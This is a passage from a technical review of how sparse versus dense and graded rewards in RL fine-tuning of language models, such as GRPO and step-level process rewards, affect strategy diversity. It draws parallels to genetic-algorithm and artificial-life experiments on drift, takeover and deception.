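The paper's abstract and theorem describe different learning rules. In the abstract, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. This is the replicator rule, which leaves the ratio between tied answers unchanged. Only the softmax rule in the theorem makes tied answers collapse to one. The paper also claims that the theorem holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, but adding either one changes the objective, and with a KL penalty the optimum keeps tied answers at their starting ratio.

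This also assumes that each method, rather than each wording of a solution, has its own logit. Suppose A stands for 300 differently worded algebraic solutions and B for 100 solutions with diagrams, each with a probability of 0.1%. If every wording has its own logit, all 400 solutions have the same probability and the same advantage, so they grow at the same rate and the ratio of algebra to diagrams stays at 3:1 even under the softmax rule. For that ratio to rise, reinforcing one algebraic solution must also make the others more likely. Shared weights probably have some effect of this kind, but we can't calculate its strength from the equations.

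In an experiment in the same paper, an agent moves across a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. Thirty-five routes lead to one endpoint and seven to the other, so choosing evenly among the routes would give a ratio of 5:1. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both endpoints early on but ended up at the one with more routes almost 100% of the time. Overlap between routes may explain this, because routes in a grid pass through the same squares and reinforcing one route to an endpoint can make others to the same endpoint more likely. The paper's remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group.

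### Drift and fixation

Even a rule that preserves ratios on average can lose a strategy by chance. Suppose a population has two individuals of type A and two of type B, all equally fit, and each of the four members of the next generation copies a randomly chosen parent. One type disappears in the first generation with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If the population instead shifts to three As and one B, B disappears in the next generation with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. Without mutation, a lost type never returns, so eventually the whole population has the same type, which biologists call *fixation*.

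Larger populations drift more slowly. Each generation, the chance that two randomly drawn individuals differ falls on average to 1 − 1/N times its previous value, where N is the population size. It halves in about 2.4 generations when N is 4 and in about 44 when N is 64.

Training a policy involves similar sampling. If B has a probability of 0.1, a group of eight answers contains no B 43% of the time, and B then gets no reinforcement from that group, however good it is. Rad and colleagues describe this randomness with the *Wright–Fisher* model, the standard mathematical account of drift. The random part of each update is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the group size.

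Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, compare learning with biological evolution term by term. They analyze a natural policy gradient that chooses between two actions with noisy rewards. The equation has a selection term, proportional to the learning rate and the gap in average reward, and a drift term that grows with the square of the learning rate. A high learning rate therefore acts like a small population. Another term resembles mutation and pushes the policy back toward an even mix of the two actions. It is unclear how much the mutation-like term matters for language models, because developers rarely train them with natural policy gradients.

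Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, combine average behavior and drift in their diversity decay theorem. It covers three ways of training a model to reason, which are GRPO, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In STaR, the model generates solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other.

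| Method | Average effect on correct answers | Effect of sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | The most common answer takes over | Small disturbances |
| GRPO | Ratios stay the same | Drift toward one or a few answers |
| DPO | Probabilities become equal | May leave a subset dominant |

The theorem applies only to these three methods and not to every scalar reward, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar themselves note.

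The result for GRPO appears to contradict Rad and colleagues, who find that the leading method takes over even without noise. The results differ because Rad and colleagues use the softmax gradient, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that updates follow replicator dynamics. Their STaR result also depends on how they model the update. A model that learned to match its correct answers exactly would reproduce A and B at 3:1, so filtering out mistakes does not by itself make one method take over. DPO equalizes individual answers rather than strategies, so a method with 300 possible wordings would still end up three times as common as one with 100.

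Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their predictions on a simulated policy with twelve possible solutions, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. They counted a run as fixed when one solution reached a probability of at least 75% and its strategy at least 90%. STaR collapsed almost immediately. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to become fixed with batches of 16 samples, and had not become fixed after 5,000 steps with batches of 64. This fits the prediction that larger samples slow drift, though five runs per setting on a twelve-item policy are weak evidence about language models. It is also unclear where the noise entered, because the GRPO update they list for the theoretical version of the simulation contains no sampled quantity.

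Their model of drift leaves out that GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal, which should protect diversity. With a perfect pass-or-fail verifier and 99% of answers correct, fewer than 8% of groups of eight have mixed rewards. Even in those groups, a correct answer gets only a small positive advantage, because most of the others are correct too. Drift among correct strategies should therefore slow as accuracy approaches 100%, and it may stop before one strategy has replaced all the others.

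Verifier errors keep the policy drifting at random even when every answer is right. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, about 34% of groups still have mixed rewards and so produce updates. These updates favor no method on average.

### How group normalization connects density to diversity

Group normalization reinforces each success more strongly when rewards are sparse. Suppose one answer in a group of eight succeeds under a pass-or-fail reward. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure has −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of only +1.

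The total upward push is larger with four successes than with one, at 4 compared with 2.65, but it is shared among four answers. If algebra and diagrams are equally likely to produce a success, four successes all use the same method in only one-eighth of cases, while a single success always puts the entire upward push behind one method. The model then samples that method more often, so that method is more likely to produce the next success. A low hit rate can therefore give the model a lasting preference for whichever method happened to succeed early. Larger groups are more likely to contain successes from both methods, but a lone success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of +7.9.

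Partial credit can soften this effect. If three of the seven failures earn 0.4, the success gets +2.19, those three answers get +0.38 each, and the remaining four get −0.83 each. Methods that came close gain probability along with the one that succeeded. Whether this preserves diversity depends on whether partial credit goes to several methods or mostly to one.

Later in training, finer reward resolution may have the opposite effect. The table compares groups of four answers.

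| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | no update |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0.98, 0 | +0.59, +0.59, +0.55, −1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores. If every answer in a group is correct but one scores 0.98 instead of 1, that answer gets the same penalty as a complete failure among three successes. When the group also contains a failure, as in the last row, the 0.02 gap has little effect.

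Fine-grained rewards should therefore keep selecting among correct answers after a pass-or-fail reward has stopped doing so. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes the related point that many policy-gradient methods can keep updating without limit on a single kind of rewarded event. If diagrams consistently score slightly lower than algebra, training should keep removing them. If the small differences are random errors by a reward model, every group still produces full-sized advantages, and drift continues indefinitely. If the finer scores favor the rarer method, training should at first make the mix more even.

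This last step is an inference from the arithmetic that only experiments can test. It predicts that once nearly all answers are correct, a pass-or-fail reward will remove few further strategies, while a finely graded reward will keep changing the mix. A fair test would use the same tasks and definition of a correct answer under both rewards, count strategies separately from wordings, and include several training runs, because drift can make different strategies dominate in different runs.

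### Which tokens an outcome reward changes

A single reward for a complete answer may also affect some parts of the answer much more than others. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* that such a reward concentrates learning on *branching tokens*, the few words that commit the model to an approach, such as "Assume for contradiction" at the start of a proof.

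All tokens in one answer share the same advantage, so the concentration appears only when we average over many answers. In the earlier example, the model uses algebra in 70% of attempts and succeeds 90% of the time with algebra and 30% with diagrams, for an overall success rate of 72%. Before normalization, a token that opens an algebraic solution has an average advantage of +0.18, and one that opens a solution with a diagram has −0.42. If answers using "so" and "thus" are equally likely to be correct, both words have an average advantage of zero. Repeated updates therefore narrow the choice of method but have little effect on the choice of wording.

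Tan and colleagues present this argument as intuition, not proof. It explains only the loss of less reliable methods, because if algebra and diagrams are equally reliable, the opening token also has an average advantage of zero.

Even then, the model may lose diagrams indirectly. If it uses algebra three times as often as diagrams, it also gets three times as much practice at carrying it out. Under the plain policy gradient, and with no transfer between the methods, its algebra initially improves three times as fast. Algebra then becomes the more reliable method, so the token that opens it starts to earn more reward on average.

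Measurements in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* confirm that a few tokens have an outsized effect. At the first training step, the product of log-probability and advantage, each measured relative to its average, had a mean of 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. These top tokens are not necessarily branching tokens. Because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, even a nearly certain token is only slightly above average, while an unlikely token can be far below it. The largest values therefore probably come from unlikely tokens in low-scoring answers, and training makes those tokens even less likely.

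Tan and colleagues discuss reward timing but do not compare outcome rewards with process rewards. Process rewards, which score each step, could spread learning over more of the answer, but they could also directly narrow the choice of method by scoring some correct solutions higher than others.

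## Evolutionary experiments on graded and all-or-nothing fitness

Researchers in evolutionary computation varied fitness signals decades before anyone trained language models on rewards. Many of them used *genetic algorithms*, which keep a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s. In each generation the algorithm scores every string, chooses parents, favoring high scorers, and makes offspring by mutation, which flips single bits, and by *crossover*, which joins part of one parent to part of another. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, describe selection as a push toward quality that reduces genetic diversity, and mutation and crossover as a push toward novelty that increases it. The fitness signal affects how strong selection is.

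### How fast one individual takes over

*A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) compares selection rules by their *takeover time*, the number of generations a single best individual needs to fill the population with its copies when selection acts without mutation or crossover.

Under *tournament selection*, the algorithm draws s individuals at random, copies the best of them, and repeats until the next generation is full. Let Q be the share of the population that is not of the best type. A tournament copies one of these individuals only if all s contestants come from that share, so on average

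Q(t+1) = Q(t)^s

With one best individual among n, Q starts at 1 − 1/n, and after t generations it equals 1 − 1/n raised to the power s^t. Takeover is complete when Q has fallen to 1/n. Since ln(1 − 1/n) ≈ −1/n, this happens at

t* ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

A better individual takes over a population of 128 in about 9 generations with tournaments of two and about 3 with tournaments of eight. Even in a population of a million, takeover with tournaments of two takes only 24 generations. Drift slows in proportion to population size, but takeover slows only with its logarithm, so a large population gives much less protection against selection than against chance.

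The outcome of a tournament depends only on which contestant scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 100. Under *proportionate selection*, an individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to its fitness, so the size of the lead matters a great deal. With two types, the odds in favor of the better one are multiplied each generation by the ratio of their fitnesses. The table applies these rules to one individual with fitness 1 among 127 less fit ones.

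| Selection rule | Fitness of the others | Generations until 127 of 128 are copies of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 0 | 1 |
| Proportionate | 0.4 | 11 |
| Proportionate | 0.98 | 480 |
| Tournaments of two | anything below 1 | 9 |

An all-or-nothing score causes no selection until a variant succeeds. If parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, the first success then becomes the parent of the entire next generation. If failures instead get partial credit of 0.4, the successful variant takes eleven generations to take over the population, though a graded score may also have started removing variants long before the first success. The effect of finer fitness scores on selection pressure therefore depends on how the algorithm turns scores into offspring, much as the effect of finer rewards in GRPO depends on how the trainer turns them into advantages.

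A search can end too early when the best type so far takes over the population quickly. Goldberg and Deb analyzed Genitor, an algorithm that always replaces the worst individual. At its strongest setting, the best type initially grows about 7.4-fold per generation, compared with twofold for tournaments of two. They suspected that the resulting premature convergence had led Genitor's designer to try very large populations and several populations at once.

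Weaker selection doesn't solve the problem by itself. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews a proof about TwoMax, a function that scores a string by its number of 1s or 0s, whichever is larger, so the all-ones and all-zeros strings are equally good. The algorithm picks parents completely at random, and a new offspring replaces one of the worst individuals if it scores at least as well. The population almost always loses one of the two solutions unless it is large relative to the length of the strings. Once it contains the all-zeros string, for example, copies of that string displace everything that scores lower, including the strings still climbing toward all ones. A mutation would then have to flip every bit at once to reach the other solution, which for 30 bits has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

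The two solutions have the same score once complete, but their graded scores differ while they are evolving. When one is completed first, selection on the graded score eliminates the other.

### Hitchhiking on the Royal Road

Takeover copies whole individuals, including their flaws. *Hitchhiking* is the spread of a useless or harmful trait because it sits in the same individual as a beneficial one. Suppose the first bit of a string is worth 10 points and the second is worth 1, so the string 10 scores 10 and 01 scores 1. If 10 takes over before crossover has produced 11, its 0 spreads to the whole population, and only a mutation can restore the useful second bit. Goldberg and Deb point out that this can happen in genetic algorithms even when the score is a simple sum.

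Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, encountered hitchhiking in a problem they had designed to be ideal for a genetic algorithm. The target was a string of 64 ones, divided into eight blocks of eight. One version gave points for completing single blocks and then for increasingly large combinations of neighboring blocks. The other gave points only for single blocks and for the whole string. Mitchell and colleagues ran each version 50 times with a population of 128.

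| | With intermediate rewards | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Each complete block of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Each complete pair of blocks | 16 | 0 |
| Each complete half of the string | 32 | 0 |
| The complete string | 64 | 64 |
| Mean generations to the target | 590 | 427 |
| Median generations to the target | 542 | 372 |

The population reached the target faster without the intermediate rewards, by about 2.7 standard errors. The researchers had expected those rewards to serve as stepping stones.

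With intermediate rewards, a string that has completed its first two blocks earns 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 points, while one that has completed only the last block earns 8. Descendants of the first string spread through the population, often carrying 0s in their other half, and the completed last block can disappear. Without the pair bonus, the scores are 16 and 8, so the second string has a better chance of surviving until crossover combines the two.

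The timing fits this account. A random starting population contains about four complete blocks, so the search begins with some useful variety. The first complete pair appeared after 28 generations on average, and the first complete half after 152. The algorithm capped each string's expected offspring at 1.5 per generation, so a successful pair could fill the population in as few as 12 generations, long before the next stage. In a typical run tracked by Mitchell and colleagues, one or more blocks elsewhere in the string became much rarer as the first pair spread, and sometimes disappeared.

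The experiment varied both reward resolution and the size of the gaps between scores. Each string received one fitness score in both versions. Diversity here means the variety of partial solutions within one population, since only one complete solution exists.

Neither version was all-or-nothing, because both rewarded single blocks. If only the complete string had earned a reward, just one string in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) would have scored, and the algorithm would have had nothing to guide its search. The results show that extra bonuses can hurt when the score already rewards the useful parts, but they aren't evidence in favor of sparse reward. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that intermediate rewards might help with longer strings or differently sized bonuses.

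Hitchhiking still occurred without the bonuses. *Relative Building-Block Fitness and the Building Block Hypothesis* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1992) compared the genetic algorithm with much simpler *hill climbers*, which change one string at a time. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1994) repeated the comparison on a function that gave rewards only for single blocks. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm scored an average of 61,334 strings before finding the target. A hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell needed only 6,179.

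The hill climber never lost a completed block, and its unfinished blocks kept changing because most flips left the score the same and were accepted. Two other hill climbers, which accepted only improvements, did not find the target within 256,000 evaluations. Random movement among equally scored strings therefore helped the search.

In a later variant, the researchers kept the graded levels but made the steps between them small. A string with one complete block had fitness 1.2, and a string with a complete pair had 1.4. In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly and the population kept all eight basic blocks throughout. The researchers had also enlarged the population to 2,000 and put unused bits between the blocks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the smaller steps alone. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest say that such designs need selection strong enough to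 preserve useful blocks but slow enough that one of them doesn't crowd out the rest.

### Rewards for simpler functions in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied a problem that turned out to require intermediate rewards. They used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate, and compete for the energy that runs them. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce.

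A program could multiply its energy supply by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The multiplier ranged from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"). EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Each reward was all-or-nothing, because a program got nothing for a function if even one bit of its output was wrong. The gradation came from how many functions a program was rewarded for.

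| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The EQU-only populations failed despite testing more programs, an average of about 21 million different ones each, compared with about 12 million when every function earned a reward. Zero successes in 50 populations is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below 46%.

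Rewards for simpler functions helped because they preserved instructions that EQU could use. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Without the simpler rewards, selection would not have favored keeping those 22 instructions.

The EQU-only programs were still selected for faster copying. They tended to have smaller genomes, whereas programs in the other populations had usually grown longer before they acquired EQU. When the reward for a task is sparse, an unrelated selection pressure can therefore dominate, and here that pressure may have moved programs away from EQU.

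EQU could evolve without a reward for any particular simpler function. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two simpler functions, with ten populations each, and at least one population evolved EQU every time. The 23 successful populations in the main experiment also differed widely. They took between 51 and 721 genetic changes to reach EQU, and their first successful programs used between 17 and 43 instructions to perform it. Graded reward therefore allowed many routes to EQU. These differences are between runs and don't show how many methods coexisted in any one population. We also can't compare them with diversity under the sparse reward, which produced no solutions.

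Some routes to EQU also included mutations that lowered fitness. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the last mutation before EQU disabled one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried this mutation, but one of them produced the program that performed EQU. Reversing the mutation in that program destroyed the new function. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared one step earlier. Stronger selection could have eliminated the programs with these mutations before they had any offspring.

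### A distance score that points the wrong way

In Avida, programs that earned intermediate rewards usually had parts that the final function needed. With a *deceptive* fitness function, by contrast, following improvements in fitness leads the search away from the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) define a problem as deceptive, for practical purposes, if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable amount of time.

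The main example is a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to nearby walls, and four others show the rough direction of the goal. A small, evolved neural network turns these signals into movement. The obvious fitness score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out.

The mazes contain dead ends that stop just short of the goal. Suppose one robot finishes in a dead end 2 meters from the goal, while another finishes 6 meters away, partway along the correct, longer route. The first robot scores higher, so its offspring take over the population. To get closer to the goal, they would first have to move away from it, which lowers their score. On the harder of the two maps, the population must explore regions of much lower fitness before it can find a complete route.

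Lehman and Stanley compared this score with *novelty search*, which ignores the goal and rewards behavior that differs from what the population has done before. It measures novelty as the average distance to the k most similar behaviors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new behavior, and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbors in the current population and in an archive of behaviors that were novel when they first appeared. Suppose k is 3 and we describe each robot's behavior by where it stops. A robot whose nearest neighbors stopped 1, 2 and 3 meters away has a novelty of 2. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbors at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 meters, has a novelty of 0.2. As a dead end fills up, robots that stop there score lower, and robots that stop somewhere new have an advantage.

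Novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations than evolution guided by distance to find robots that reached the goal. On difficult mazes, evolution guided by distance almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Both methods used the same algorithm for evolving neural networks, which protected new network structures from immediate competition, but that protection was not enough to get robots evolved using the distance score out of the dead ends.

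The experiment changed what the score measured while keeping the reward dense, so it does not show that sparse reward beats dense reward. Novelty and distance both give each attempt a finely graded score that can distinguish almost any two attempts, so reward resolution and hit rate were high in both conditions. Both scores also arrive only at the end of the attempt. An all-or-nothing reward for reaching the goal would have been a different test, and it would have given no guidance to a population of robots that never got there.

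A robot that reaches the final goal gets the best possible distance score, so an ideal optimizer would do equally well with this score or a pass-or-fail one. Analyzing the optimum alone would miss the failure, which came from the path that evolution took.

Novelty search requires someone to decide how to compare behaviors, and the range of possible behaviors must be small enough to explore. Lehman and Stanley recommend it mainly for deceptive problems that meet both conditions, not as a general replacement for goals.

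### Why the results are compatible

Each experiment changed something different about the fitness signal.

| Experiment | What changed | Where the additional or alternative score led | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Road | Bonuses for combining blocks | Toward parts that already earned points | Slower with the bonuses |
| Avida | Rewards for simpler functions | Toward parts of the complex function | Success only with some of these rewards |
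| Maze | Distance to the goal or novelty | Into dead ends (distance), or to unexplored places (novelty) | Better with novelty |

A finer score can provide information about which direction to search, and it can make some individuals reproduce faster than others. In Avida, the rewards for simpler functions provided information before any program could perform EQU, when the EQU reward alone provided none. On the Royal Road, a string could get the pair bonus only if it had already earned points for both blocks, so the bonus added little information but a lot of selection pressure. In the maze, the distance score provided plenty of information, but much of it was misleading.

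The harm from lost diversity depends on whether a successful type takes over the population before search finds the missing parts of the solution. On the Royal Road, a pair of blocks could spread to the whole population in about 12 generations, but the next stage took more than 120, and blocks that the solution needed disappeared in between. Takeover probably did less damage in Avida because its programs reproduced without crossover. One line of descent had to collect every part of EQU itself, so it could not have used parts from rival lines that died out. Avida also placed each offspring in its parent's cell or a neighboring one, which limited how fast a successful program could spread.

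Graded fitness can therefore help find a solution while reducing diversity. Success rates measure only the first effect. Of the three experiments, only the Avida experiment included a condition that rewarded only the final task, so it is the only one that directly compares graded fitness with all-or-nothing fitness for that task.

### Which effects should appear in gradient-trained agents

Deception should carry over most directly, because it comes from the reward and doesn't depend on how the agent stores its behavior. In the odd-number sum example, partial credit for a miscounted diagram shifted training toward diagrams. If the model could learn algebra with practice but keeps miscounting its diagrams, rewarding the diagrams is like rewarding a dead end near the goal. Algebra gets less practice, and once it falls to 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no algebraic solution,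 so training has few chances to correct the shift.

A weaker form of hitchhiking can occur in language model training. When an outcome reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage, a careless step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that made it work. The effect is weaker because a model can begin its next answer like the successful one and continue differently, whereas a genome passes on its hitchhiking mutations together with the beneficial ones. Over many answers, harmful habits therefore tend to become less likely. Hitchhiking should matter most when successes are rare and each update uses few samples, but this is a prediction from the form of the update, which the evolutionary experiments do not test.

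The takeover times do not apply to GRPO, where the speed of change in a policy depends on the learning rate and on the weights that different answers share. GRPO also has no equivalent of crossover between two stored solutions. But with GRPO's normalization, as with tournament selection, a designer can't assume that a small bonus will have a small effect.

The Avida result corresponds to a hit rate of zero. The EQU-only populations still evolved toward faster copying, but a model that never succeeds under a pass-or-fail reward gets no GRPO updates from that reward and keeps its existing mix of methods. A training run can therefore appear to preserve diversity only because its reward is too sparse to change the model.

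## Controlled comparisons of sparse and dense rewards

To isolate the effect of reward density on diversity, an experimenter can train the same agent twice, once with a sparse reward and once with a dense one, and compare how diverse its behavior is after training. Few published experiments do this. In those that do, the denser reward often adds information about what a good attempt looks like, so its effect may come from that information rather than its density.

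Most comparisons measure only how well or how fast the agent learns. In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Park, Kim and colleagues switched agents in simulated control tasks from a sparse reward to a potential-based dense reward during training. This improved sample efficiency and success rates in navigation and robot-arm tasks, but a higher success rate doesn't show whether an agent can still reach the goal by several routes. The same limit applies to Xue and colleagues' four-level reward for ocean-engineering programs, which raised accuracy, and to Vastola and Rajan's analysis of learning speed. The comparisons below measure some form of diversity or something related to it.

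### Step scores for a data-analysis agent

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about data files. The agent works over several steps, writing code, running it and reading the output. One version received only an outcome reward for its final answer. The other also received a score for each step from a second model, DataPRM, which can run its own code to check the agent's work. DataPRM gives 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to a recoverable error, and 0 to an error that leads to a dead end.

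The combined reward is

R = ½ × outcome + ½ × average step score

The agent receives the reward once, at the end of the attempt, so the experiment made the reward finer-grained without changing its timing. Suppose a group contains these four attempts.

| Attempt | Step scores | Combined reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.05 |
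| Correct after first guessing a wrong column name | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | +1 | +0.89 |
| Wrong only at the last step | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.38 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Wrong from the second step on | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 | −1 | −1.31 |

With the outcome reward alone, policy entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step scores added, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The model trained with step scores was also more accurate, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark of data-analysis questions and 64.8% on another. Its pass@3 improved during training, but the outcome-only model's did not.

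Qiu and colleagues conclude that finer rewards let the model explore more thoroughly, and they think the higher entropy probably explains the gain in pass@3. But pass@3 also rises when a model becomes more reliable. If the chance of solving a problem on one try rises from 50% to 60%, pass@3 rises from 87.5% to 93.6%, even if the model uses the same method every time. Neither entropy nor pass@3 shows how many ways of analyzing the data the agent kept.

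The step scores also contained information that the outcome reward lacked. DataPRM learned from more than 7,000 examples whose final step labels came from a much larger model, so an agent trained with DataPRM learns indirectly from that model. A fair test of resolution alone would need a pass-or-fail reward based on the same information.

The grade of 0.5 for recoverable errors may matter too. Qiu and colleagues found that existing process reward models often gave such errors low scores, even in attempts that ended with the right answer. If DataPRM gave 0 for the wrong column name, the second attempt in the table would receive 0.875 instead of 0.94. The reward would still be finely graded, but it would discourage trial and error more. When they used DataPRM to pick the best of 16 finished attempts, adding the 0.5 grade raised accuracy from 39.8% to 40.9%. They did not test the grade's effect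 in reinforcement learning, where it could have influenced entropy.

Finer scores also raise the hit rate here. Qiu and colleagues used groups of four, so if each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, 41% of groups have identical outcomes and the outcome reward gives them no update. The combined reward can still distinguish attempts in those groups. As shown earlier, when all four attempts are correct but one scores slightly lower, here because it began with a wrong guess, GRPO penalizes that attempt as much as if it had failed. This should discourage exploratory steps late in training, yet entropy stayed higher with the combined reward, so group normalization alone doesn't explain the result.

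### Step rewards from the model's own continuations

Singh and colleagues tested a dense reward that needs no larger model to supply labels. They cut each answer at five points and sampled several continuations from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the correct answer to estimate the chance of success from that point. They then credited each segment with the change in this estimate from its start to its end. This is called a *Monte-Carlo reward* because it relies on random sampling.

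Suppose the model solves the odd-number sum by drawing the right square of dots, but then miscounts them. The trainer samples four continuations after the drawing, and three reach 400. It samples four more after the miscount, and none do. If the estimated chance of success is assumed to start at 0.5, it rises to 0.75 after the drawing and falls to 0 after the miscount. The drawing therefore gets a credit of +0.25 and the miscount −0.75, whereas outcome-only GRPO would penalize both steps equally.

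In one study, Singh and colleagues shifted the credits so that they averaged zero within each answer, rescaled them, and added them to the usual GRPO advantage:

credit for a token = A + αw

Here A is the advantage of the whole answer, w is the token's share of the step credit, and α sets the weight of the dense reward. Because the step credits average to zero, they mostly move credit between parts of an answer instead of favoring one answer over another. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to changing only the timing of the reward.

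Over 14 pairs of runs with α between 0.25 and 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy within 3 percentage points of its accuracy with outcome-only GRPO. Over eight pairs with α = 5, it ended 12.4 points lower than with outcome-only GRPO.

Singh and colleagues tracked entropy in two smaller sets of runs, with two seeds at each dense-reward weight (α). With α = 5, entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, while accuracy on a fixed set of problems fell from 25% to 12%. With α = 0.5, entropy stayed between 0.18 and 0.20. KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large at the higher weight. A policy can become more random as it gets worse, so the rise in entropy is not evidence that the model kept more useful strategies. These runs also compare a strong dense reward with a weak one, not a dense reward with a sparse one.

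The step credits remained accurate even as the model's accuracy fell. The dense part of the update pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the best direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.969. As a control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the credits among the positions in each answer. At α = 4, over five seeds, the model trained with correctly placed credits ended 7.4 points below the model trained with shuffled ones, possibly because shuffled credits partly cancel out over many answers while correct ones keep pushing the policy the same way. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may have over-optimized the dense reward, but their experiments don't establish the cause.

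Singh and colleagues also trained on problems where nearly every attempt fails, since dense rewards might be most useful there. In this set, 89% of groups had identical outcomes. The dense reward still produced updates from those groups, but accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average, while outcome-only GRPO raised it by 2.6 points. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows that a signal can produce updates without teaching the model to solve the problems.

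### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Step rewards can require many extra tokens. When Singh and colleagues sampled four continuations at each cut, the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated. With the same number of tokens, training with outcome-only GRPO completed 584 updates, while training with the Monte Carlo reward completed only 50. The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether the experimenter holds tokens or updates equal.

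| Held equal | Accuracy with the Monte-Carlo reward, compared with outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.9 points lower |

These figures come from twelve seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a lower learning rate than in the study of weights. The time comparison stops when the Monte-Carlo runs have used up their token budget. In a further study, Singh and colleagues trained models with four kinds of dense reward for as long as outcome-only GRPO took to use up its token budget. On average, all four scored below outcome-only GRPO, by 1.1 to 5.2 points. A less compute-intensive version, which predicts the chance of success without sampling continuations, finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal time.

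Other training recipes may give different results. Singh and colleagues note that VinePPO, which also estimates success by sampling continuations, outperformed GRPO in its original tests. Their version uses fewer continuations and a different training recipe, so it does not reproduce those tests.

These numbers also matter for studies of diversity, although Singh and colleagues don't discuss this. In the 11 models studied in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, an average of 73% of the entropy loss happened in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A model with 50 updates may therefore look more diverse than one with 584 simply because training has changed it less. Comparing models at equal accuracy, or plotting diversity against accuracy throughout training, would reduce this problem.

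### A dense reward on the same entropy curve

*The Entropy Mechanism* compares sparse and dense rewards by their effect on entropy. Its experiments included outcome-reward algorithms and PRIME, which scores intermediate steps with a reward model that learns from final outcomes during training. PRIME's rewards are therefore dense in timing, but they come from the same correct-or-incorrect labels as an outcome reward.

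Entropy fell toward zero with PRIME too. Accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve

R = b − a exp(H)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. As entropy falls, accuracy rises toward a ceiling of b − a. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the same curve fitted PRIME and two algorithms that use outcome rewards, GRPO and RLOO. At any given entropy, the three algorithms therefore reached about the same accuracy. The curve does not show how fast each one moved along it, so PRIME may still have lost entropy more slowly or more quickly than the others.

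If one curve described both of Qiu and colleagues' runs, the run with higher entropy would have been less accurate, but it was more accurate. Their step scores therefore seem to have changed the relationship between entropy and accuracy. *The Entropy Mechanism* allows for such exceptions, noting that studies with other models or training data have found different entropy patterns.

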